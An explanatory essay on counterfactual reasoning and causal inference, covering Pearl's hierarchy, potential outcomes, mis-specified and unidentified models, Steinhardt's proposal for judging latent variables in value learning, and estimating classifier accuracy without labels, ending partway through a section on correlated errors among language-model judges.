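# Using counterfactual reasoning to infer policy effects and preferences that the data never show

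## What is missing from the data, and what is a counterfactual?

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen, or would have happened, under conditions that did not occur. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use it when no dataset contains the quantity they want. A city that has never charged drivers for entering its centre may have years of traffic counts, but no data on how a charge would affect traffic. A supermarket's receipts list what a shopper bought at the posted prices, but not her utility function, the scale on which she values each product against the others and against her money. The log of a car driven by an expert records steering angles and braking times, but not the driver's goal, such as arriving early or keeping the passengers comfortable.

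The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, treats policy effects, consumers' utilities and drivers' value functions as instances of one problem. Each is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that nobody records. The term is also common outside machine learning. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, gives the examples of depression, intelligence and legislators' ideology, which researchers try to infer from roll-call votes. The quantities at issue here are absent from the data, unlike those that a trained model represents internally but does not report in its output.

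A *parameter* is a number in a model that is adjusted to fit the data, such as the weight on smoking history in a formula for cancer risk. A *predictive model* is fitted only to predict recorded outcomes as accurately as possible, for instance to forecast next week's milk sales from past receipts. Economists contrast predictive models with *structural models*, which specify how latent quantities produce the recorded behaviour, such as how a shopper's utilities lead to purchases. A model is *mis-specified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, as when a straight line is used to model a curved relationship.

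A quantity is *identified* when unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Suppose every receipt from a fruit stall shows only the total for one apple and one pear. Even a million such receipts would not determine the price of an apple, because any split of the total fits them all. A receipt for a single apple would determine it, and so would the assumption that the two fruits cost the same. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) states a similar condition for causal questions: all causal models that fit the assumptions and the available data must give the same answer.

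### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) sorts questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Sales records are enough to establish a first-level fact, such as that toothpaste buyers also tend to buy floss. A second-level question is what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. Sales records alone can't answer this, because customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises.

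Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, take one invented drug through all three levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% show high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. Scaled up to 10,000 patients, the model gives these numbers:

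| | Drug, survived | Drug, died | No drug, survived | No drug, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 0 | 245 | 105 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 0 | 750 | 2,025 | 4,725 |

If we know only which patients took the drug and which survived, we have only the column totals. Of the 2,900 patients who took the drug, 2,150 (74%) survived. Of the 7,100 who did not, 2,270 (32%) survived. These rates are sound for prediction, so learning that a patient in this hospital is on the drug should raise our estimate of her chance of survival.

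Doing is different. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and Pearl writes it do(X = x). If a health official gives the drug to all 10,000 patients, only the 2,500 resistant ones live, so P(survival | do(drug)) is 25%. If she withholds it from everyone, 4,000 live, or 40%. The ranking has flipped, and the reason is resistance, which here is a *confounder*: a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Resistant patients are more likely to get the drug, because of their blood pressure, and more likely to survive with or without it. (The doctors' own selective practice beats both blanket policies, with 4,420 survivors.)

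Real records show the same pattern. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each with 350 patients. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had used it for more of the easy cases. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an extreme example, an imaginary clinic where the better treatment has an observed recovery rate of zero because doctors give it only to elderly patients whom neither treatment helps.

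The third level concerns cases whose outcome is already known. For example, 4,830 patients went without the drug and died, and we want to know how many would have lived had they taken it. The standard calculation has three steps, which *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers hidden facts from the known outcome, in this case that 105 of the patients were resistant. Action changes only the treatment, so that all of them get the drug. Prediction reruns the model with that change, and only the 105 survive, so the drug would have prevented about 2% of these deaths. This is a *counterfactual* in the strict sense, a statement about what would have happened in the same case had something been different.

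That calculation used the whole table, including the split by resistance, and in general no experiment can replace it. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two models of a clinical trial. In the first, the treatment has no effect, and half the patients live and half die with or without it. In the second, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half. A randomised trial of any size would show 50% survival in each arm under both models. But a patient who was treated and died would have died anyway under the first model, and would have lived without the treatment under the second.

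The two models illustrate a general problem. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, complete data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the next. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one. Answering the remaining questions takes assumptions as well as data, and much of the field consists of working out which assumptions suffice.

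### One observed outcome per case

Statisticians arrived at the same difficulty by another route. In the *potential outcomes* framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s, each case has one outcome for every option it might face. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y_t(u) for the outcome of unit u under a treatment t, and Y_c(u) for the outcome of the same unit under a control condition c. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

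Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Nobody can observe both terms, and Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. If a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, her score at the end is Y_t(u), and the score she would have had on the standard programme can never be observed. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, treats this as a missing-data problem. A patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives four more years. She would have died after one year if she had been given the new surgery, but that outcome can never be recorded. At least half of the data needed to calculate individual effects is always missing.

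People often draw causal conclusions about single cases. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure that the switch did it. Holland replies that this confidence rests on the assumption that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and that the person would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. In what he calls the scientific solution, we assume that the unit is stable enough for yesterday's measurement to stand in for the outcome that today's experiment cannot show. The assumption may be very reasonable, but nobody can test it directly.

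The other way out, which Holland calls the statistical solution, gives up on the individual and asks for the average effect over a population:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

The two terms can come from different people, so a trial with a treatment group and a control group can estimate T. For the invented drug, T is 25% minus 40%, a loss of 15 percentage points. But because T is an average, it can hide large effects on individuals. It is zero in the trial where the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half.

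Raghavan and Bareinboim show that experiments can sample some third-level quantities, although researchers have often taken the fundamental problem to mean that they can sample none. Suppose that experimenters record which option each person is inclined to choose, and only then assign an option at random. They can now measure how people who would have declined the drug fare when they take it. This is a third-level quantity because it joins a person's natural choice to the outcome of a different one. Raghavan and Bareinboim still assume that experimenters cannot send one unit through the same mechanism twice. For example, a patient who has taken the drug and then an antidote may have built up a tolerance, so she counts as a new patient in the experiment.

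### Two meanings of counterfactual reasoning

Steinhardt uses "counterfactual reasoning" in a broader sense than the third level, to mean making good predictions in "a wide variety of counterfactual worlds" as well as in the actual one. By a world he means a distribution, a set of conditions under which data might arise, and he counts any reasoning that yields correct statistical conclusions across many distributions.

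In the invented drug example, a predictive model fitted to the hospital's records of treatment and survival forecasts 74% survival for patients on the drug. That forecast is right in this hospital but badly wrong in one that gives the drug to everybody, where 25% survive. A model that was good at counterfactual reasoning in the broad sense would be right about both hospitals, and about one where resistance is rarer. This differs from counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense because none of these forecasts concerns a patient who has already died.

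Success in the broad sense also doesn't guarantee success in the strict sense. The two rival models of the clinical trial make identical forecasts for any hospital that draws on the same population and assigns the treatment at random, whatever share of patients it treats, but they still contradict each other about the woman who took the treatment and died. What the broad sense covers therefore depends on which worlds one includes, and Steinhardt leaves that fairly open by referring to "reasonable" counterfactuals.

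Some usage falls between the two. Bottou and colleagues, whose paper Steinhardt recommends as an overview, studied the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. Their central question is how the system would have performed while the data was being collected if its operators had changed it. Like a strict counterfactual, this question is about a specific period in the past, but its answer is an average over many page views.

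The following sections use *counterfactual reasoning* in Steinhardt's broad sense, because the proposals for inferring preferences and goals depend on prediction across many situations. The noun *counterfactual* keeps its strict sense. What an untried policy would do is a second-level question about an intervention, and answering it usually doesn't require a strict counterfactual, even though the question contains the word "would".

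### Why causal and counterfactual reasoning overlap without coinciding

Steinhardt describes causal reasoning as a type of counterfactual reasoning in which the alternative worlds typically differ from the actual one by an intervention. Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference researcher at Johns Hopkins University, objected in a comment on the post that the two overlap, but neither contains the other.

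His example of counterfactual reasoning that is not causal is missing data. A pollster who wonders how the people who hung up would have answered is asking about something that did not happen, but she need not be asking about the effect of anything. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) gives a clearer example. A student skipped the revision class and failed the exam. One can ask the causal question of whether she would have passed had someone forced her to attend. One can also ask whether she would have passed had she been observed attending, with nobody intervening. In that case she attends for whatever reasons students normally have, so if keen students are the ones who attend, she is probably keener in that imagined world too. Park and colleagues conclude that interventions and counterfactuals are separate ideas that can be combined but need not be, whereas Pearl's hierarchy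 builds counterfactuals out of interventions.

Shpitser pointed to the statistician Philip Dawid for causal reasoning without counterfactuals. Dawid's overview *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) bases causal inference on decision theory. A doctor facing a new patient needs two forecasts, one for giving the drug and one for withholding it, and chooses the option with the better forecast. She never has to assume that the patient already has an outcome for each option, one of which no one will ever observe.

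Dawid and Pearl have disagreed about this for some twenty-five years. According to Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Pearl turns a model that contains chance into a deterministic one by adding hidden variables that fix in advance how each patient would respond. Dawid doubts that such variables always correspond to anything real, and holds that counterfactuals are meaningless where they do not. Beckers accepts the doubt but not the conclusion. He argues that if a model includes every cause and some chance remains, a patient's potential outcomes are independent of one another. In the trial with 50% survival in each arm, his rule gives the woman who died a 50% chance of having lived without the treatment, whereas the two deterministic models gave 0% and 100%. The dispute matters to a court deciding whether the treatment killed her, but not to a city considering a traffic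 charge, because all three accept forecasts about interventions.

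## Why can an accurate model be wrong about what it does not observe?

A model can forecast recorded outcomes accurately and still be wrong about an unrecorded quantity. One possible reason is that the model is mis-specified, so even its best parameter values are a compromise. Another is that the quantity is not identified, meaning that several models match the data exactly but give different values for it. These two problems need different remedies.

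### A straight line through a curve

Steinhardt illustrates mis-specification with a straight line fitted to a quadratic. Suppose that y = x² exactly, with no noise, and that the values of x are spread evenly between a and b. The line with the smallest average squared error then has slope a + b. To see why, write x as m + u, where m is the midpoint of the interval and u is the distance from it:

x² = m² + 2mu + u²

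m² is constant, and u² takes the same values on both sides of the midpoint, so neither affects the line's slope. That leaves 2mu, which has slope 2m, or a + b.

| Range of x | Best line | Variation in y explained | Forecast at x = 10 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 94% | 9.8 |
| 2 to 3 | y = 5x − 6.17 | 99.7% | 43.8 |
| −1 to 1 | y = 0.33 | 0% | 0.33 |

The first two lines fit well, and would fit new data from the same range equally well. But their estimates of the effect of x on y are 1 and 5, and no other number would be more correct, because a quadratic has no single slope. Steinhardt writes that for a mis-specified model, it is not even clear what inferring the parameter correctly would mean.

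This is different from overfitting, in which a model is too flexible for the amount of data and fits the noise. More data helps with overfitting, but here there is no noise, and another million points between 0 and 1 would still give a slope of 1. Steinhardt's post blurs the distinction with a second example, the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce rates. A commenter, Rafael Harth, objected that this correlation is a coincidence, which makes it look like ordinary overfitting.

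Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best-fitting slopes in a linear regression depend on where the inputs lie if and only if the true average response is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same model, make no mistakes, and report different slopes. Over a narrow range of inputs, a line may also fit so closely that no realistic sample would reveal the curve.

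The usual margins of error are little help in detecting when a model is wrong, since they are calculated as if it were right. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of homelessness to data on 505 Los Angeles census tracts. When they dropped the assumption that the model was right, the standard error on the coefficient for industrial buildings rose from 0.32 to 0.59, making an apparently clear association doubtful.

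The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), uses the rule to define a fitted quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. It adds that this is an ideal and that all real models are mis-specified to some degree.

### Two coins that usually agree

Fitting a quadratic instead of a line removes the mis-specification in this example. Steinhardt notes that, in general, maximising the predictive accuracy of a well-specified model recovers the correct parameters as the data grow, under some technical conditions. These usually include the condition that the parameters are identified, which can fail even when the model is well specified and the other conditions hold.

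Suppose that two coins, X and Y, each land heads half the time and agree on 80% of tosses. X may cause Y, if X lands first and a device then gives Y the same face with probability 0.8. Placing X heads up by hand would then make Y land heads with probability 0.8, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8, where 1 means heads. But there may instead be a hidden third coin that X always copies and Y copies with probability 0.8. In that case, placing X heads up by hand would not affect the hidden coin, so Y would still land heads with probability 0.5.

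The two mechanisms produce identical records, with 40% double heads, 40% double tails and 10% of each mismatch. Both models match these records perfectly and correctly forecast that Y will be heads on 80% of the tosses where X is heads, so no test on further records can tell them apart. An experimenter could probably tell them apart by setting X by hand a few dozen times and watching Y.

X lands heads by itself on half the tosses, and Y is heads on 80% of those. On the other half, we do not know what Y would have been if X had been heads. If we set X to heads, the probability that Y is heads must therefore be between 0.4 and 0.9, but the records cannot narrow it further.

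A correlation produced by a common cause can be very stable. In his comment on Steinhardt's post, Shpitser gave the example of siblings' eye colours, which are reliably correlated although neither sibling's eye colour affects the other's.

A lack of correlation also does not show that there is no effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients take a treatment, and half of each group recovers. The treatment may do nothing, or a quarter of all patients may need it to recover but never take it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

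### The causal hierarchy theorem

The coins and the treatment illustrate what Bareinboim and colleagues call the *causal hierarchy theorem*, the result that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. A higher level *collapses* into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model about the lower level also agrees with it about the higher. If doing collapsed into seeing, for example, we could work out the effect of every intervention from passive observations alone.

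Doing never collapses into seeing, meaning that observational records alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For any true model, the proof constructs a rival that produces the same records but has different effects. If some of the recorded variables depend on one another, the rival can have a single hidden variable that drives them all, like the third coin, so that intervening on one recorded variable does nothing to the rest. If the recorded variables are all independent, the rival can contain an effect that does not show in the records, as in the treatment example. Neither more computing power nor more data of the same kind can distinguish the two models.

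The theorem is about what data can establish without assumptions. Researchers often assume *faithfulness*, which is roughly the condition that effects do not happen to cancel out in the data. With this assumption, they can often recover part of the causal structure from observational data. Faithfulness would rule out the hidden benefit in the treatment example, but it would not show which mechanism is correct in the two-coin example, because each one explains the correlation without any cancelling.

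*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that passive records also do not determine the results of actions in chains of decisions, where each action affects the next situation. It also shows that knowing the result of every action an agent could be made to take does not determine what passive records will look like, because those records also depend on how the actions were chosen.

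Latent variables can also be unidentified, even when nobody plans to intervene. Electronic health records, for instance, reflect both a patient's physiology and the care process that produced the entries. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that such records do not determine how the underlying physiology relates to the patient's outcome. They therefore do not determine the effect of changing that physiology either.

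Imai describes researchers who estimate a latent factor, such as depression, from several recorded indicators. Many then relate an outcome to the estimated factor and interpret the result causally, although their statistical model fits two different causal structures equally well. *Natural Latents* considers two agents who make identical predictions about everything they can observe, but whose models may contain different latent variables. It looks for conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent variables are a function of the other's.

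### Inferring utilities from purchases

In Steinhardt's notation for structural models, x is what we know about a shopper, such as her age and the prices she faces, z is her utility function, and y is what she buys. The model gives a probability p_θ(y, z | x), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. Adding up over all possible utility functions gives

p_θ(y | x) = Σ_z p_θ(y, z | x)

which forecasts purchases directly from x. Economists call this a *reduced-form* model.

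The natural way to recover the utilities is to find the θ that best predicts the recorded purchases, then use it to *impute*, or fill in, each shopper's utility function from her characteristics and purchases. For a new shopper with no recorded purchases, the imputation uses only her characteristics. If the structural model is well-specified and its parameters are identified, this gives the right distribution of utilities in the limit of unlimited data. Otherwise, z may not be the shopper's utility function, despite its label. Steinhardt adds that shoppers may not even have preferences that a utility function could represent.

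His example is a shop whose customers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but whose data don't include temperature. The model may attribute this preference to a recorded variable that happens to follow the temperature. If the shop tends to discount cold drinks in summer, shoppers will look more sensitive to price than they are, and a manager who relies on the model will expect too much from a discount in January.

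The model's estimates of each shopper's utilities may also become less certain, because a taste that changes with the weather looks like one that changes for no reason. Or the model may put the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together, so that small random influences can determine the choice. Suppose a shopper buys iced tea on 90% of warm days and hot tea on 90% of cool ones. If half the days are warm, she buys each drink half the time. A model without temperature will infer that she is indifferent between them, although she has a strong preference on any given day. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all three distortions in practice.

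The forecast for this shopper is accurate because she does buy iced tea half the time. The reduced-form model is right even though the structural model is wrong, so checking the forecast against more receipts of the same kind will not expose the error. The error would show up if the structural model were used to predict her purchases at a kiosk that opens only in summer.

Recording the temperature and adding it to the model usually solves the problem, but not if the shop discounts cold drinks on every warm day and on no others. Temperature and discount then always change together, so we cannot tell from the receipts which one shoppers are responding to, even with both in the model. The model is no longer mis-specified, but the effect of the discount is still not identified.

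In Steinhardt's other, higher-stakes example, timber auctions, a seller needs to know the bidders' utilities to predict their bids under new rules. Models that infer goals from behaviour can go wrong in the same way, for instance if they leave out human error and so treat mistakes as preferences.

### Would better data or a stronger learner help?

Two commenters on Steinhardt's post doubted that mis-specification was the real problem. One of them, Adhyyan Narang, blamed the data. He pointed out that a well-specified model can also perform badly in new conditions if it has too little data. His example, from his own work, was a classifier that does well on ordinary inputs but poorly on inputs that an adversary has slightly altered. He thought that the data are either too few or plentiful but not rich enough to identify the latent variables, and that the second case arises only in mis-specified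 models.

Narang is right that richer data would help in many of these cases. Points from the whole range between 0 and 3 would make it obvious that a line is the wrong shape, but someone would still have to choose a better shape, since refitting the line would only give another slope, 3. His last claim is false in the two-coin example, where the effect of setting X is unidentified even with unlimited data and both models well-specified.

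Roger Dearnaley blamed the learner. He argued that any AI system able to learn human values would have to be capable of scientific research, because learning values is itself a research project in anthropology. He compared such a system to a practical version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis. If it had fitted a straight line to data that plainly followed a parabola, it would try other models until it found one that appeared to be well-specified.

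This answer works for the quadratic example but not for the coins, where both candidate models already fit perfectly. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) construct a class of neural networks flexible enough to reproduce any causal model at all three levels. They prove that a network in this class can match the passive records perfectly and still give the wrong answer about an intervention, because other networks in the class match the same records but give different answers. They conclude that the network also needs assumptions about the causal structure.

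A model that predicts accurately can also fail to learn an unobserved quantity that could be worked out from its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a comparison model with direct access to the planets' masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

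Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its coordinates, and corrected it. After that correction, a network that could see the last 100 positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When Liu and colleagues let it see only the last two, it represented force instead, and they could decode force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the network that saw 100. The ellipse-fitting network still made better forecasts, so anyone choosing between the two on predictive accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less well.

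Dearnaley could fairly reply that these small networks are nothing like the researcher he has in mind, and that a capable physicist could work out the force from the same orbits. But even a capable researcher could not work out the coins' mechanism from the records alone, because they support both mechanisms equally. The researcher would set X by hand and see what happened, which means collecting a new kind of data. Without an experiment, the learner could still choose a mechanism, but its choice would depend on which one it considered simpler or more plausible beforehand.

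## What did safety researchers propose?

Some AI safety researchers turned to counterfactual reasoning because they worried that a trained model may fail without warning in conditions unlike those of its training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. One is *distribution shift*, where developers train a model on data from one distribution, p₀, and people use it on data from another, p*. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones, yet are often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

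Asking how a model would perform on the test distribution p* resembles asking what would have happened in a different world. Amodei and colleagues write that distribution shift is, in some sense, "a particular type of counterfactual". They expect progress on counterfactual reasoning to help with this problem.

The standard ways of handling the shift rest on strong assumptions. One is *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y | x), stays the same. This assumption fails in the invented drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, because the survival rate among patients on the drug drops when an official gives it to everyone. Nobody can test the assumption without outcomes from p*, so a failure could easily go unnoticed.

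Another common assumption is that the model is well-specified, in which case the same parameters are best under both distributions. Very flexible models make this more plausible. But with finite data, even a learner that can represent every computer program can only choose among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature may be longer. This limit would also apply to the AIXI-like learner Dearnaley had in mind.

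### A standard for judging latent variables

Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, developed the counterfactual view in his 2017 post on latent variables. A parameter θ in a mis-specified model may have no true value, so he calls a value of θ good if it predicts well on many different counterfactual test distributions, not just one. The values that a model imputes to a latent variable z, such as a shopper's utility function, must also lead to good predictions across many distributions. He concludes that any aspect of z that someone could measure in some counterfactual world must then match reality. For a utility function, this includes every aspect that could lead to a specific action in some situation. The model will also correctly predict the effect of an intervention if the intervention produces one of the distributions considered.

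The standard gives sensible verdicts on the earlier examples. No straight line predicts x² well over every range, so no slope counts as good. The two explanations of the coins tie on the records, but only one of them can be right about a world where somebody places X heads up by hand. A model that takes the tea drinker to be indifferent fails at the summer kiosk. (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt later proved a theorem in this spirit about agents that act well in many different worlds.)

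The guarantee covers only differences that would show up in at least one world on the list. If we leave out the world with the hand-placed coin, the two explanations tie again. If a smoker would behave the same way in every situation whether he enjoys smoking or wants to stop, no forecast of his behaviour can settle which is true. Steinhardt says the standard does not require z to match reality in every respect.

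He cared about this mainly because of *value learning*, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want and act on it. The value function is a latent variable in value learning, and any mistake in it directly affects what the system does. The system's actions will also tend to create situations that were not in its data, where a mis-specified model is least reliable. Rohin Shah reposted the essay in 2018, in a sequence on value learning, to address the proposal that designers write down a model of human biases by hand and use it to infer preferences from behaviour. Shah expected such a model to do better than one that assumes people are perfectly rational, but it would still be mis-specified, and he presented the essay as an explanation of why that is a more serious problem than it seems.

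Steinhardt conceded that he had described a goal but not a method. Nobody observes the counterfactuals, so it is unclear how to train a model to do well on them. He did suggest better tests, since most benchmarks repeatedly measure the same kind of prediction on a fixed distribution, whereas the examiner in a Turing test can ask a machine about any hypothetical situation. He offered to help pay for benchmarks that require counterfactual reasoning.

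Shpitser, commenting on the post, did not see how counterfactuals avoid mis-specification. In his view, researchers sometimes want to know a counterfactual, and mis-specification is then one of the problems they have to deal with. He is right about the method, and Steinhardt's concession nearly grants this. A manager who has only the old receipts still needs a model to forecast sales at the summer kiosk, and a bad model will give her a bad forecast. Steinhardt's standard becomes useful once someone can produce a few of the other worlds, by running an experiment or collecting data elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested training on many distributions at once, which one of them had found to work for speech recognition. They added that such a model would need testing on distributions very different from those used in training.

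Shpitser recommended *doubly robust* methods to deal with mis-specification. These combine two models, at least one of which must be correct. For instance, a pollster could model both who hangs up and how people answer, and her estimate would be sound if either model were right.

### Specifying only part of a model

Another commenter on the post wondered whether a well-specified model of human preferences is possible, since perfect accuracy might require modelling every neuron. Amodei and colleagues start from a similar difficulty. If nobody can specify the whole model correctly, we can look for methods that need only part of it to be correct. A *partially specified model* makes assumptions about some aspects of a distribution and few or none about the rest.

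Their example is a linear regression. With one input and no constant term, it is

y = w*x + v, where E(v | x) = 0

Here v stands for everything else that affects y, and the only assumption about it is that it averages zero at every value of x. It may be skewed, or vary more when x is large. Multiplying both sides by x and taking averages gives

E(xy) = w*E(x²) + E(xv)

The last term is zero, so w* = E(xy) / E(x²). With unlimited data we could compute both averages, so w* is identified even though we know almost nothing about the noise. The same w* gives the smallest squared error however x is distributed. This is a simple case of the *method of moments*, which sets averages in the data equal to the averages that the assumptions imply. Econometricians have built many tools on this idea, but as of 2016 machine-learning researchers had made little use of it for this purpose.

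The method drops the assumptions about the shape of the noise, but the part the researcher does specify, here a straight line, still has to be right. The curve y = x² lies above its best-fitting line at both ends of the range and below it in the middle, so what is left after subtracting the line does not average zero at every x. This is why the line's slope depended on the range.

Amodei and colleagues compare this to a contract in software engineering. Most machine-learning systems come with an implicit promise to work if new data has the same distribution as the training data, a condition that is rarely true and hard to check. A partially specified model needs the two distributions to match only in the respects it specifies. Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether the approach could handle complex problems or would be limited to simple situations and cautious predictions.

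### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Unsupervised risk estimation* applies the idea to a model's accuracy on new data whose right answers are unknown, which makes accuracy a latent quantity. An estimate could be useful even if the model is very inaccurate, because the estimate would only have to be low. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, point out that the task is impossible without assumptions, since unlabelled data contains no information about how the right answers depend on the inputs. They assume only that certain pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed.

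Suppose that three spam filters, A, B and C, sort the same messages and nobody checks the results. A and B agree on 74% of messages, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%. We assume that the filters make their errors independently, and that each filter is as likely to be wrong about spam as about genuine messages. Two filters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if p_A and p_B are the accuracies of A and B,

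agreement of A and B = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

It helps to measure each filter's skill as c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect filter. The equation then becomes

c_A c_B = 2 × (agreement of A and B) − 1

and the three agreement rates give

c_A c_B = 0.48, c_A c_C = 0.40, c_B c_C = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_A² = 0.64. If c_A is 0.8, then c_B is 0.6 and c_C is 0.5, so the filters are right 90%, 80% and 75% of the time. Two filters would not be enough, because they give one equation for two unknowns.

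But c_A could also be −0.8. Then c_B is −0.6 and c_C is −0.5, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 25%. Filters with these accuracies agree with each other exactly as often as filters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, so no number of messages can rule this out. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, derives the same solution in terms of error rates and removes the ambiguity by assuming that every classifier does better than chance. Steinhardt and Liang describe a model that has learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 and is then used in a place where the two names are swapped. Its error rate jumps, but the unlabelled images are the same as before, so their method reports the *optimistic risk*, the lowest error obtainable by any renaming of the classes.

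The independence assumption matters just as much. Without it, the agreement of two filters depends on how often they are wrong together:

agreement = 1 − e_A − e_B + 2e_AB

where e_A and e_B are the two error rates and e_AB is the share of messages that both get wrong. Suppose that the filters are right only 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, but that A and B are both wrong on 14.5% of messages and each of the other pairs on 15%. All three agreement rates come out as before.

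| Assumption about the errors | A is right | B is right | C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, filters better than chance | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Independent, filters worse than chance | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Overlapping | 75% | 70% | 65% |

If half the messages are spam, the three cases also produce records that are identical in every other respect. Filters that make the same errors agree with each other, just as accurate filters do, so anyone who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will overestimate the filters' accuracy here.

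A similar problem arises when classifiers make more errors on one class than on the other. Suppose that half the messages are spam, and that each of three filters passes every genuine message but independently catches only 60% of the spam. Each filter is right 80% of the time. Any two agree on 76% of messages, so the algebra gives an accuracy of 86%. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve this version by also using how often each classifier gives each answer and how the answers of three classifiers vary together. They still assume that errors are independent within each class and that most classifiers do better than chance.

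Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on three classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and beverages. The classifiers relied on adjectives, surrounding phrases and verbs, respectively, and the system's designers had worked to keep their errors independent. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. They then added a fourth classifier and dropped strict independence. Among the solutions that fit the agreement rates, they chose the one with the least dependence between errors. The estimates were then off by 0.5 points on average. On a harder task, using brain scans to tell which passage of a novel someone was reading, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

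These are good results, but preferring the least dependence is still an assumption. For the three spam filters, this method would always return 90%, 80% and 75%, even if the last row of the table were correct.

Steinhardt and Liang extended the approach from counting errors to other measures of loss, including ones that depend on how much probability a model gave to the right answer. Their method requires the input to split into three parts that are independent given the right answer, but it works however the model was trained and however far the new data is from the old. They tested it on images made by combining every third pixel from each of three different pictures of the same handwritten digit, then dimming the pixels according to their distance from the centre. The method estimated the error accurately even under heavy dimming. They could also use it to retrain the model without new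 labels, which made the model slightly worse when the dimming was mild but much better when it was severe.

Steinhardt and Liang constructed the images to satisfy the three-part assumption, so the experiment tests the mathematics and not whether real data satisfies the assumption. They call the assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and leave open whether the method could still work with some dependence between the parts.

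### Language models that make the same mistakes

By 2026 developers routinely had language models grade the work of other language models, and many treated agreement between several such judges as a sign that an answer was right. This is the same inference as with the spam filters. It relies on the judges making errors independently, and the evidence is strongly against that. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

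Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost for a panel of judges from seven model families. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

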